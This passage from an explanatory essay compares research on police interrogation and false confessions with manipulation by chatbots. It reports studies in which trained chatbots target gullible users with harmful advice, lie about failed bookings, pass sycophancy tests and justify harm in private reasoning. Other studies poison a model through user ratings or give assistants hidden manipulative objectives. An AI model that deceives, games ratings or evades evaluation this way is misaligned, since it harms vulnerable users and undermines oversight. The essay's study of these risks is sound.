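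The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having most users reward good advice. The background notes for the gameable minority implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes for everyone else implied that they could make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and give the others proper advice. In two cases that differed only in the description of the person's character, the same trained model gave a harmful reply to one person and a sound reply to the other.

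The model also targeted gameable users when the notes did not describe them as gullible, as long as something else set them apart. Some users gave high ratings to one kind of reply and the rest gave them to another, so the model could get the highest ratings by telling the two groups apart.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

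Standard tests also missed the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Reading the model's reasoning would not have reliably revealed the problem either, because when the researchers let a trained model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

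This is an early result, and no real person took part. The researchers decided which users would reward harm and wrote the cues into the background notes, which probably made those users easier to recognise than in real life. The models were small by current standards, though the harmful behaviour appeared in a 27-billion-parameter model too. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeting, but not that any commercial chatbot has learned to do it.

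A user study by Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite and which was published at about the same time, adds to the concern but doesn't settle this question. In that study, training models on people's judgments led the models to convince those people that wrong answers were right. The people were real, but the models had no information about individual judges, so they could not single anyone out.

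*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user's ratings could change a model for everyone. The attacker asks the model to toss a coin and give either a true or a false statement, then rates only the false one highly. Hundreds of such ratings, mixed into the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, were enough to make it repeat invented facts in other contexts. Here the user exploits the model, but the exploitation works in both experiments because the training uses ratings without checking whether the answers deserved them.

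Tests on real people are scarce partly because they would be unethical. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation over long conversations, includes exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, and its developers used a language model as the victim so that nobody would be harmed. No published study appears to have trained a chatbot on real users' ratings and then checked whether it treated susceptible people differently.

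### Why averages hide targeted harm

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users are susceptible and that 80% of their conversations go wrong, while everyone else's go well. If all users chat equally often, the overall rate of harmful conversations is 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016, or 1.6%. The chance that a random check of 50 conversations finds nothing is

(1 − 0.016)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.45.

The auditor would therefore find no harmful conversations about 45% of the time, and would need to check 186 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding even one. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every harmful conversation. GPT-4.1 missed one in five when Srivastav and colleagues did not tell it what to look for. With a detector that misses that many, a check of 50 conversations would find nothing about 53% of the time.

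A second chatbot could have the same 1.6% average rate of harmful conversations but spread the harm evenly across its users. Each user would then have about a 15% chance of at least one harmful conversation in ten. With the targeted chatbot, a susceptible user could expect eight harmful conversations in ten, and other users would have none. The targeted chatbot is therefore far more dangerous to susceptible users.

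Average rates of false confession can hide the same kind of difference. Mourtgos and Adams estimate a rate of about 1%, but the risk could be much higher for a 14-year-old and much lower for a confident adult with a lawyer.

Targeted harm would be much easier to find if the auditor could sample only susceptible users, because two conversations would both be clean just 4% of the time. A company rarely knows who these users are, but it can send a chatbot the same request from a range of invented people and compare the replies, much as Williams and colleagues did with their matched cases. This works only if some of the invented people show the cue that the chatbot has learned to respond to. For example, an auditor who varied only age and gender would miss a chatbot that responds to signs of loneliness.

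### Does tailoring make a message more persuasive?

Researchers disagree about how much difference targeting makes to real people. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that short AI-written messages could be more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological traits, in advertising, health and politics. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in roughly two thirds of trials, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025). This figure compares GPT-4 with a human, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the personal information.

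In a large study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. They credited the models' persuasiveness mainly to replies packed with factual claims. If they are right, a system that can produce many relevant factual claims has most of the available persuasive advantage, even if it knows nothing about its user.

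In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised donation appeals raised more money than general ones in one experiment but not in the other. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than the alternatives in both, and systems often misjudge people. A chatbot that mistakes half of its female users for men will send many of them messages meant for someone else, which could cancel out the gains from the users it judges correctly.

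Pooling the existing studies can't yet resolve the dispute. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation together with a hidden objective. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who each chose an everyday question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships. Participants filled in a long questionnaire on their background, personality, moral values and life goals. They also rated a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again.

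The assistant had a harmful hidden objective, a prosocial one or none, each with or without the participant's questionnaire answers, which made six conditions. A harmful objective might be to make the user depend on the chatbot or spend more money, and the prosocial counterpart would be to encourage support from other people or cheaper options. The table gives the average belief shift in points. Positive numbers mean beliefs moved towards the hidden objective or, where there was none, towards the statement.

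| Assistant's objective | With personal profile | Without personal profile |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 10.38 | 9.70 |
| Prosocial | −0.36 | −2.77 |
| None | −0.50 | 3.45 |

Assistants with a harmful objective moved people by about 10 points, and the personal profile added less than one point. Across the four groups with a hidden objective, personalisation had no significant effect (p = .350), but this doesn't rule out a moderate one. For the harmful objective, the published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to 5 points for the profile's added effect, and 5 points would be about half of the total shift.

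Shen and colleagues suggest that prosocial assistants achieved little because many people already agreed with them. They also report that the four groups with a hidden objective moved by 5.83 points on average, compared with 1.44 for the groups without one. But the mean of the four averages in the table is only about 4.2. It reaches 5.83 only if movement away from a prosocial objective counts as positive, so the reported figure overstates how well hidden objectives worked in general. The comparison between personalised and generic assistants doesn't have this problem.

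The researchers also applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations, but none of their scores correlated well with how far people's beliefs moved. Akbulut's policy studies had similar results. Language models did better when asked directly to predict each person's new rating from the conversation, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding the person's profile clearly helped only one of the four models, so the profiles seem to have contained little information about whose beliefs would be easy to change.

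In a small replication with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash, beliefs moved by 15.8 points on average, compared with 15.7 in the main study. These figures count movement in any direction, so they don't show whether Gemini steered people as well as the main study's model did.

Even the generic assistants in this study could read everything the participant wrote, and they had instructions to attend to the participant's emotional state. The experiment therefore tested how much a questionnaire adds, not whether a chatbot gains from adapting to a person's reactions, as a detective does when choosing which excuse to offer a suspect.

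*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. In the study, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. In four short conversations, GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions the participants had chosen. In two of these, the model received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only after the first two conversations.

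Before they knew, participants rated the adaptive chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. Across all four conversations, people moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

This is a large effect from a very small study, and its cause is uncertain. The ordinary chatbot had neither the measurements nor the instructions to adapt, and Wei and colleagues did not test a version given false measurements. Random numbers labelled as heart rate might have changed the model's tone just as much. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more statements, which could have made it more persuasive whether or not it identified people's feelings correctly.

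### Interests and weaknesses

These studies are easy to misread because "personalisation" covers two things. A system can fit its *arguments* to a person's interests. If someone wants to save money, it can mention that a plan is cheap, and the person can check whether that is true and decide how much it matters. A system can also fit its *pressure* to a person's weaknesses. If someone can't bear disapproval, it can sound disappointed when they hesitate. This gives the person no reason to choose the plan but makes refusing it unpleasant.

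The same fact about a person can be used to help them or to manipulate them. A chatbot that knows its user is lonely could suggest a local club, or it could hint that nobody else understands them. Listing what a system stores about people therefore doesn't reveal whether it manipulates them. Interrogators also use knowledge in both ways. An officer who knows that a suspect misses his children could arrange a phone call, or could suggest that confessing is the quickest way home.

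Matz, Salvi and Hackenburg mainly tested arguments fitted to people's traits, backgrounds or views. Their results matter for political advertising but show little about what happens when a system finds what makes a particular person give in. Wei's chatbot adjusted its tone to signs of a person's state at that moment. This is closer to pressure, but nobody established that the chatbot had identified a weakness.

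Shen's assistants could apply pressure through tactics such as guilt, flattery and fear of missing out. But the researchers drew three tactics at random for each turn, and the assistant could use at most one of them, so it could not pick from the whole list the tactic most likely to work on an anxious or lonely person. The assistant was also instructed not to mention any trait the participant had not brought up in the conversation. The lack of a personalisation effect is therefore good evidence about adding a profile to an already persuasive assistant, but weak evidence about pressure aimed at a known weakness.

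Two other experiments dealt with weaknesses more directly, but neither shows whether pressure works better when it is fitted to a real person's weaknesses. All of Sabour's assistants had the participant's personality results, so that study can't show what difference the results made. Williams and colleagues compared susceptible users with others, but the users were simulated.

Researchers could test the idea safely with something trivial, such as answers to a memory quiz. They would first use Gudjonsson's scale to measure how each person responds to leading questions and to criticism. One chatbot would then use the person's own scores to choose between criticism and leading questions. Another would follow the same instructions with a stranger's scores. If people abandoned more correct answers with the chatbot that had their own scores, the information about their weaknesses would have to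 be the reason.

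## Interviewing that seeks information instead of a confession

Tailoring pressure to a suspect's weaknesses helps only an interviewer who has already decided what the answer should be. British police began to move away from that approach in the 1980s, after a series of false confessions embarrassed the courts.

### From the Confait case to PEACE

In April 1972, firefighters found Maxwell Confait dead in a burning house in south-east London. Three local youths, aged 14, 15 and 18, confessed after police questioned them without a parent or lawyer in the room. The eldest had an intellectual disability. All three were convicted at trial. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1975, after medical experts showed that the time of death did not fit the confessions.

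An official inquiry and a royal commission followed, and in 1984 Parliament passed the Police and Criminal Evidence Act. The Act and its codes of practice introduced recorded interviews and an independent adult to support young or mentally vulnerable suspects. Officers were not taught a new way to ask questions until 1992, when PEACE, a model for interviewing both witnesses and suspects, was introduced. Norway, Australia and New Zealand have since adopted it.

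Schell Leugers et al. describe the principle behind information-seeking interviews as neutral inquiry. The officer tries to get a complete and reliable account, whether or not it points to the suspect. A confession is still valuable, but it isn't the main goal.

PEACE stands for five stages. Suppose £900 has disappeared from a shop's safe overnight, and a camera shows an employee at the back door at 9 p.m.

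1. *Planning and preparation.* The officer works out what the police still need to know, what evidence they hold and when to mention it. The officer also looks for innocent explanations, such as a forgotten phone.
2. *Engage and explain.* The officer puts the employee at ease, explains what the interview is about and sets ground rules, for example that "I don't know" is a perfectly good answer.
3. *Account, clarify and challenge.* The employee describes the whole evening without interruption. The officer then asks about gaps, and only after that raises anything that conflicts with the evidence.
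4. *Closure.* The officer sums up the account so that the employee can correct it, and explains what will happen next.
5. *Evaluation.* The officer compares the account with the other evidence, follows up whatever can be checked and reviews how the interview went.

The challenge in the third stage is the closest PEACE comes to an accusation. But the officer is asking about a real discrepancy, and a good explanation can resolve it. A Reid interrogator would treat the same explanation as an objection to overcome.

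The last stage, checking the confession against other evidence, is difficult because a confession can distort that evidence. Kassin and colleagues describe an analysis of DNA exonerations in which 78% of the false-confession cases also contained several errors in other evidence, such as faulty forensic science or a mistaken eyewitness. In cases with several errors, the confession was the error most likely to have come first. An officer who checks a confession against a laboratory report therefore needs to know whether the analyst had already heard about the confession.

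### The interviewer's tools

PEACE is one version of what American researchers usually call science-based interviewing. The approach has four main tools, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Interviewers of every school value rapport, but researchers define it in different ways. Russano, Meissner and colleagues distinguish relational tactics, such as finding common ground, from conversational ones, such as listening closely and accepting that the person is free not to talk (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Practitioner-Designed Science-Based Interviewing and Interrogation Course*). Studies of real interrogations and laboratory interviews link rapport to more information and more true confessions, probably because it makes people more cooperative. Kassin and colleagues give no pooled effect size for rapport.

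A friendly interviewer doesn't reliably protect innocent people from confessing falsely. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which police officers questioned 234 men about cheating. Building rapport got more confessions from the guilty men than direct questions did, and no innocent man confessed under any approach. But in another experiment the paper describes, with only innocent participants, a friendly interviewer got more false confessions than a stern one. Rapport can also turn into minimization if the interviewer pretends to be working in the suspect's interest.

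Open questions, such as "Tell me everything you did that evening", let people answer in their own words. Leading, repeated and either-or questions produce more inaccurate details, especially from vulnerable people, though again there is no single effect size to report. Open questions also help courts assess confessions. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined 66 false confessions from DNA exoneration cases and found that 62 contained accurate details that were not public. Such details are much better evidence if a recording shows that the officer asked only open questions, since the suspect can't have learned them in the interview.

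The Cognitive Interview has the strongest support of the four. The interviewer asks the person to think back to the setting and report everything, however trivial. The person may also close their eyes, draw a sketch or tell the story in reverse order. A 2010 meta-analysis cited by Kassin and colleagues found that the method increased correct details by 1.20 standard deviations, or about 14 details on average. Incorrect details rose by only 0.24 standard deviations, and the overall accuracy of people's accounts did not suffer.

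Most of those studies involved cooperative witnesses who had seen the event. The method needs more care with suspects because it asks people to picture the scene, as did the researchers who planted false memories of crimes. A cognitive interviewer doesn't supply the event to be remembered. Asking an innocent suspect to imagine the crime would remove that safeguard, though this is an inference from the memory experiments.

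The fourth tool is to disclose true evidence late, a technique called the Strategic Use of Evidence. In the shop case, the officer would first ask the employee where they were that evening, without mentioning the camera. A thief who doesn't know about the camera may claim to have been at home. Someone who went back for a phone has little reason to hide the visit. If the officer starts with the footage, the thief can make up a story that fits it.

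In a 2021 meta-analysis, disclosing evidence late in an interview increased contradictions between guilty people's statements and the evidence by 0.70 standard deviations. Among innocent people, the difference was practically zero (−0.03). Releasing the evidence gradually also worked better than presenting it all at the start (0.81).

These experiments counted contradictions rather than confessions, and a contradiction doesn't prove guilt. An innocent person may forget an errand or be embarrassed about it, and a camera's clock may be wrong. The technique also depends on genuine evidence, because invented footage would contradict an honest employee as well as a thief.

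According to RTI, an American research institute, investigators who use this approach still control the conversation, the timing of the questions and the release of evidence. RTI therefore considers it neither passive nor permissive, though some detectives worry that it is too soft.

### True and false confessions compared

Christian Meissner and colleagues carried out the first systematic comparison of the two styles and published a journal version in 2014. In the experiments they analyzed, information-gathering produced more true confessions and fewer false ones than accusatorial questioning. Catlin and colleagues updated the analysis with 29 experiments, more than twice as many as before. They used a network meta-analysis, which can also compare accusation with information-gathering indirectly, using experiments that tested each against plain questions.

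The odds of a true confession were 0.55 times as high with accusatorial questioning as with information-gathering questioning (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.05), and the odds of a false confession were 4.41 times as high (1.77 to 10.97). Kassin and colleagues cite a 2023 version of the analysis, in which the figures were 0.56 for true confessions and 3.83 for false ones.

Converting odds ratios into numbers of people requires a starting rate. Suppose, for illustration, that information-gathering leads 60% of guilty suspects and 10% of innocent ones to confess. The odds for guilty suspects are 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.55 gives 0.825, which is a rate of 0.825 ÷ 1.825, or 45%. For innocent suspects, the odds are 10 ÷ 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.41 gives 0.49, which is a rate of 0.49 ÷ 1.49, or 33%. The same method gives the figures for direct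 questioning, the plain questions experimenters use as a control.

| Method | Guilty who confess | Innocent who confess | Diagnosticity | False share of confessions if half of suspects are guilty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Information-gathering | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Direct questioning | 38% | 14% | 2.8 | 27% |
| Accusatorial | 45% | 33% | 1.4 | 42% |

Different starting rates would change every number in the table, but the advantage of information-gathering is fairly robust. With the same starting rates and the ends of both confidence intervals that most favour accusatorial questioning, the rates would be 61% for true confessions and 16% for false ones, a diagnosticity of 3.7 against 6.0.

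Compared with accusatorial questioning, the evidence that information-gathering reduces false confessions is stronger than the evidence that it increases true ones. The confidence interval for true confessions includes 1, so accusatorial questioning might work as well on guilty suspects, a qualification missing from the review's plain-language summary. Compared with direct questioning, information-gathering produced significantly more true confessions (odds ratio 2.43) but did not clearly reduce false ones (0.69, 95% CI 0.27 to 1.78). Most of the protection for innocent people therefore seems to come from dropping accusatorial tactics, while information-gathering techniques mainly help to get confessions from guilty suspects.

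False evidence increased false confessions and cut the odds of a true confession to 0.37 times those with information-gathering (0.16 to 0.84). Only one experiment compared the two methods directly, so this result needs confirming. If it holds up, police could replace false evidence with information-gathering without losing true confessions.

The review's comparison with the 2014 results appears to contain an arithmetical error. Catlin and colleagues converted their odds ratios into standardised differences, which normally means dividing the natural logarithm by 1.65. The experiments that directly compared false confessions under the two styles had an odds ratio of 4.62, which should convert to 0.93. The published table gives 0.41, about what a base-10 logarithm would produce, and the other five converted figures fit the same pattern. This makes the effects look much smaller than in 2014,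 when this one was 0.77. After correction, the two analyses broadly agree. However, they are not independent, because the update reuses most of the earlier experiments and all four people who wrote the 2012 review also worked on the update.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Only five experiments directly compared true confessions under the two styles, and only seven compared false ones. Results varied considerably between experiments. Statistical checks also suggested that some studies with weaker effects on false confessions may have gone unpublished. Welner and colleagues object to research that relies on students or volunteers in staged exercises. That criticism casts more doubt on the size of the effects than on their direction, but the table can't predict what would happen in a murder inquiry.

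Britain doesn't provide a clean real-world test of PEACE, because recording, support for vulnerable suspects and better access to lawyers all arrived before it, and DNA testing spread at around the same time. PEACE could therefore explain only part of any drop in false confessions. A more basic problem with field studies is that researchers seldom know who was guilty. In the field studies pooled in Meissner's review, both styles got more confessions than direct questioning, but there was no way to tell how many were true.

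### Teaching the method to detectives

The American government began funding research on interviewing in 2010, after a public outcry over the brutal interrogation of terrorism suspects. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group ran the programme and also trained investigators. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a 5-Day Training on Science-Based Methods of Interrogation* (Russano, Meissner and colleagues, 2024) compared real suspect interviews by 90 investigators before and after the group's course. Afterwards, the investigators used more science-based methods and asked fewer unproductive questions, but they used accusatorial techniques as often as before.

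The newer study, now in press, evaluated a course that a serving police officer and researchers had designed for local departments. The study covered 149 interviews by 43 investigators in Arizona and Kansas. Students coded the transcripts without knowing which interviews came after the training.

| What the coders rated | Change after training, in standard deviations |
|---|---:|
| Cognitive Interview techniques | 0.40 |
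| Relational rapport | 0.39 |
| Strategic disclosure of evidence | 0.27 |
| Open questions and active listening | 0.25 |
| Conversational rapport | 0.06 |
| Accusatorial techniques | −0.05 |
| Information from the suspect | 0.13 |
| Suspect's cooperation | 0.00 |

Only the first two changes were statistically significant. The rate of admissions and confessions didn't change, and the average interview went from 72 minutes to 108.

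Russano and colleagues put more weight on a path analysis, which estimates a chain of associations. When investigators used more science-based techniques, suspects tended to cooperate more. Suspects who cooperated more tended to disclose more, and those who disclosed more were more likely to confess. Accusatorial techniques were associated with less cooperation. But the causation could easily run the other way, since it is easier to build rapport with someone who is already talking, and officers may accuse people because they resist. The study had no comparison group of untrained officers, and the researchers were evaluating a course they had helped to create.

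Both studies show that a week's training can add new habits without removing old ones. Vallano's research found minimization more effective after the interviewer had built rapport, so an officer who learns to win a suspect's trust but keeps offering excuses for the crime may get more false confessions than before. This is an inference that neither study could test, because nobody knew which suspects were innocent.

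### Evidence before an accusation

An information-gathering interview can begin with little evidence because the officer isn't accusing anybody. Kassin and colleagues propose requiring *evidence-based suspicion* before a guilt-presumptive interrogation. Police would need evidence linking this particular person to the crime, and a nervous manner would not count. They would also have to consider how reliable each piece of evidence is and whether it is independent of the rest. For example, a pathologist's finding adds little if detectives had already told the pathologist their theory.

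In the earlier example, about 23% of the suspects whom investigators chose by demeanour were guilty. By Bayes' rule, with the illustrative rates in the table of methods, a suspect from that group who confessed to an accusatorial interrogator would have only a 29% chance of being guilty. If an evidence requirement raised the guilty share of suspects to 80%, that chance would be 85%. With information-gathering interviews, the chances would be 64% and 96% respectively. Better selection of suspects makes the larger difference here, but it works by reducing the number of innocent people who are questioned and does not protect those who still are.

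Kassin and colleagues admit that people can disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is. Their wording also needs to be more precise, because they consider circumstantial evidence an insufficient basis for interrogation, yet lawyers usually class fingerprints and DNA as circumstantial. A more practical objection is that some guilty people leave no evidence and would escape interrogation. Police could still interview them without accusing them and, judging by current research, would lose few true confessions.

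### The same change in a chatbot

For AI systems, the most important lesson of this research is probably that the goal matters as well as the tactics. In Akbulut's policy studies, a model given a covert goal and told not to deceive people changed their views about as much as one told to manipulate them. A ban on invented evidence would have made little difference there, because the model could change people's views without it.

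In the earlier example of the customer who doesn't recognise a subscription, a chatbot whose goal is to save the sale has a reason to hint that confirming the order is harmless. One whose goal is to find out what happened would say that it works for the company, ask the customer to describe the problem, and then show the order record, if there is one. It would record "I don't remember ordering this" as an answer rather than treat it as resistance. Before closing the case, it would summarise what the customer said and let them correct the summary.

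Late disclosure of evidence transfers less well to customer-service chatbots. Holding back evidence makes sense when police have reason to think someone may lie. A company that hid an order record to see whether the customer contradicted it would be treating an ordinary complaint as a crime. All of this is inferred from police interviewing, and it is still unknown whether customers would give more accurate answers to a chatbot that used these methods.

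Developers' written rules already cover part of this change. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic also bars companies that deploy Claude from having it manipulate users against their own interests, for instance with false urgency. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts.

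These rules prohibit the chatbot equivalent of a false-evidence ploy. Implied promises are harder to catch because every sentence may be true. Anthropic's test helps catch them. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Minimization fails this test because an interrogator couldn't tell a suspect, "I'm making this sound minor so that you'll expect a light sentence", and still expect the tactic to work. But a written rule doesn't guarantee conduct, just as a week's training didn't guarantee it for the American detectives.

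The few tests of AI interviewers are consistent with the police research. ChatCharlie's neutral questions improved witnesses' memory, while the GPT-4 chatbot in the robbery experiment confirmed planted errors and distorted witnesses' memory. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to questioning style alone. A cleaner test would have one model interview witnesses to the same film, asking some open questions and others leading ones, and would count correct and incorrect details separately, as Cognitive Interview researchers do.

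Better interviewing also carries a risk, because rapport and open questions get people to disclose more, which helps a police inquiry but doesn't always help the person talking. A chatbot that draws out a full and accurate account of someone's troubles has also collected material for a detailed user model. A suspect who has heard a caution at least knows that the answers may become evidence. For a chatbot, the "explain" stage would have to include who will see the answers, how long the company will keep them and what it will use them for.

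## Warnings, recordings, time limits, bans and support persons

PEACE protects a suspect only as long as the officer follows it. Other safeguards come from outside the interview and apply even when the officer wants a confession. A suspect may hear a warning about their rights, be recorded or have a lawyer present, and the law may limit how long police can question them and what lies police can tell. Most of these safeguards now have some counterpart for chatbots, but the evidence that they work is uneven.

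### The Miranda warning

Miranda v. Arizona requires police to tell suspects that they can stay silent, that they can have a lawyer, and that prosecutors can use their words against them. Suspects can waive their rights, but only knowingly, intelligently and voluntarily. About four in five waive them, and innocent people seem especially willing to.

Many people don't understand the rights they are giving up. In research by Richard Rogers and colleagues, about a third of respondents thought waiving the right to silence was permanent, 46% thought police could not use a remark a suspect had asked to keep "off the record", and 62% thought saying "I might want a lawyer" was enough to request one. The team also found more than 900 versions of the warning in some 600 jurisdictions, ranging from 21 to 231 words.

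Stress makes warnings even harder to understand. Mock suspects understood the warning less well if an experimenter had first accused them of something. In one study, people with psychological or intellectual impairments understood only about a quarter of their rights. Among detained youths, 39% believed police were looking out for their best interests.

The officer who gives the warning usually also wants the suspect to talk. When Richard Leo observed live and videotaped interrogations, he saw officers present themselves as allies, describe the rights as a formality, or suggest that the opportunity to talk would soon expire. Kyle Scherr and Stephanie Madon found that innocent mock suspects waived their right to silence more often when the experimenter made it sound trivial than when he presented it as a protection.

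Later court rulings also weakened the rule. Since 1979, police have been able to infer a waiver from the circumstances instead of getting an explicit one. Since 2010, suspects who want to use the right to silence have had to say so. Police can also skip the warning by telling a suspect at the station that they are free to leave, since the rule covers only people in custody.

The closest thing to this in a chatbot is a notice that the user is talking to a machine. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has required such notices since January 2026. But people can know they are talking to a machine without knowing what it is trying to achieve. Sabour's participants knew they were discussing their choices with an AI assistant, but the assistant with a hidden objective still steered many of them towards harmful options.

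### A warning during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning that tells users during a chat how the chatbot is influencing them. The 488 participants, all American adults, each chose an everyday question to discuss with a chatbot built on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The chatbot had a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Participants sent seven to ten messages, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

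The chat looked ordinary to 250 participants. After the chatbot's third reply, the other 238 saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure it had just used (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Clicking the tag highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained which hidden incentive it might serve.

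People moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective without the warning and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. After accounting for the topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). People who saw the warning also rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable and were less inclined to follow its advice. Their confidence in their own opinion rose by about 11 points, about as much as in the other group.

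Warned participants carried on without any resistance in 40.5% of their messages, disputed what the chatbot had told them in 28.4%, and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards the objective, but this may be because people who were hard to persuade argued more.

This warning differed from Miranda in ways that could explain its success. Police give the Miranda warning before they apply most of the pressure, when an innocent person sees little need for it, whereas Smith's interface pointed to words the user had just read. Miranda lists a suspect's rights, while Smith's warning explained what the chatbot was trying to do. Smith's warning also came from the interface, not the chatbot. It was easy to act on because a user only has to give less weight to the next reply, while a suspect has to refuse an officer face to face.

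These explanations are untested. Miranda studies mostly count waivers and errors of understanding, while Smith and colleagues measured opinions. Smith and colleagues didn't try a general notice before the chat, which would have been closer to a Miranda warning. They also didn't put false warnings on an honest chatbot, so it is unclear whether people learned to recognise manipulation or would have discounted anything with a warning attached. Some participants may also have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for.

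Warnings don't work against every tactic, as Luke and Alceste found with minimization.

A more practical problem is that the interface displayed what the chatbot had planned and didn't have to detect anything. The researchers had the chatbot plan each reply before writing it, choosing at most one tactic and one incentive. They also tried labelling replies from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels agreed with theirs at only 0.01 to 0.11.

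Outside the laboratory, only the company running a chatbot could supply its plans, and a company secretly steering its users would have little reason to. A detector that works from text would also raise false alarms. In the study by Srivastav and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 19% of clean replies when it didn't know which hidden aim to look for. If such errors were independent, an honest chatbot would trigger at least one false warning in 88% of ten-reply conversations (1 − 0.81<sup>10</sup>). Users would probably soon learn to ignore the warnings, as they do with computer security alerts.

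### Cameras in the interrogation room

Thirty American states, the District of Columbia and federal law enforcement agencies now require police to record at least some interrogations. Kassin and colleagues consider this an essential reform and want police to record every suspect interview from start to finish.

In a field study published in 2014, Kassin and colleagues tested whether cameras change what officers do. Sixty-one police investigators each inspected a staged crime scene and interrogated a man playing a suspect. The researchers recorded every session but told only half of the investigators about the camera. Those who knew used less minimization, and the suspects thought these investigators were trying less hard to get a confession. The study measured tactics, so it doesn't show how many false confessions a camera would prevent.

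Recordings also capture what written reports leave out. In a 2017 study, experienced officers interrogated innocent mock suspects and then wrote reports, which often omitted tactics they had used. Compared with people who read transcripts, people who read the reports thought the questioning was less coercive and were more likely to judge the suspect guilty. Officers may not realise what they have left out. James Trainum, a retired detective, watched a recording years after a woman had falsely confessed to him and discovered that he had shown her evidence and revealed details that she then put into her confession.

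Some police worry that a camera will stop suspects from talking. Kassin and colleagues (2019) randomly decided which of 122 real suspects in a small American city would be told they were being recorded. None of those who were told refused to continue. They spoke as much as the others, and waived their rights and made admissions as often. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a study this small could not rule out a difference in admission rates of up to about 18 percentage points, assuming the groups were about equal in size and half of each made admissions.

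Recording helps less once a false confession reaches court. In Idaho, police questioned Christopher Tapp repeatedly, using polygraph tests, until he falsely confessed to a crime. He was convicted despite the recordings. Viewers often overlook pressure, and the camera angle can make this worse. Daniel Lassiter and colleagues found that people who could see only the suspect considered the questioning less coercive than people who could see the interrogator did, and that the angle affected even trial judges. Kassin and colleagues suggest that an expert witness could help jurors interpret a recording, but say this still needs testing.

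### Chat logs and outside audits

Companies can record chatbot conversations much more easily than police can film interrogations, and users can usually reread their own. But a camera affects how an officer behaves because a lawyer, judge or jury may later watch the recording. A log that only the company and the user can read is a weaker deterrent.

A chat log also usually omits the instructions behind the chatbot's replies and the contents of its user model. A reader might see a friendly recommendation and be unable to tell that a company had told the chatbot to push that product. The log resembles an interrogation video that shows only the suspect, although nobody has tested whether adding the instructions would improve readers' judgments.

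California will soon require some outside checks. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law has broad support, including from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which Raine had used before his death.

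The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companion chatbots that admit children to undergo an independent child safety audit by 2029 and another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. An auditor can see all the documents reasonably needed for the audit, but the company may restrict copying and note-taking. The state's Attorney General receives a summary and can ask for the full report only for cause. The public can read a high-level summary on the company's website.

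These audits will cover policies, internal controls and the company's tests of its own safeguards. The law doesn't require anyone to measure whether conversations changed what children believed or did. The results of Akbulut and colleagues suggest that auditors could find few manipulative cues in a chatbot that was steering its users effectively.

SB 243 adds a narrower reporting requirement. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, from July 2027 companies must send yearly figures to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from them. These reports concern suicide rather than manipulation, and they leave out anything that identifies users.

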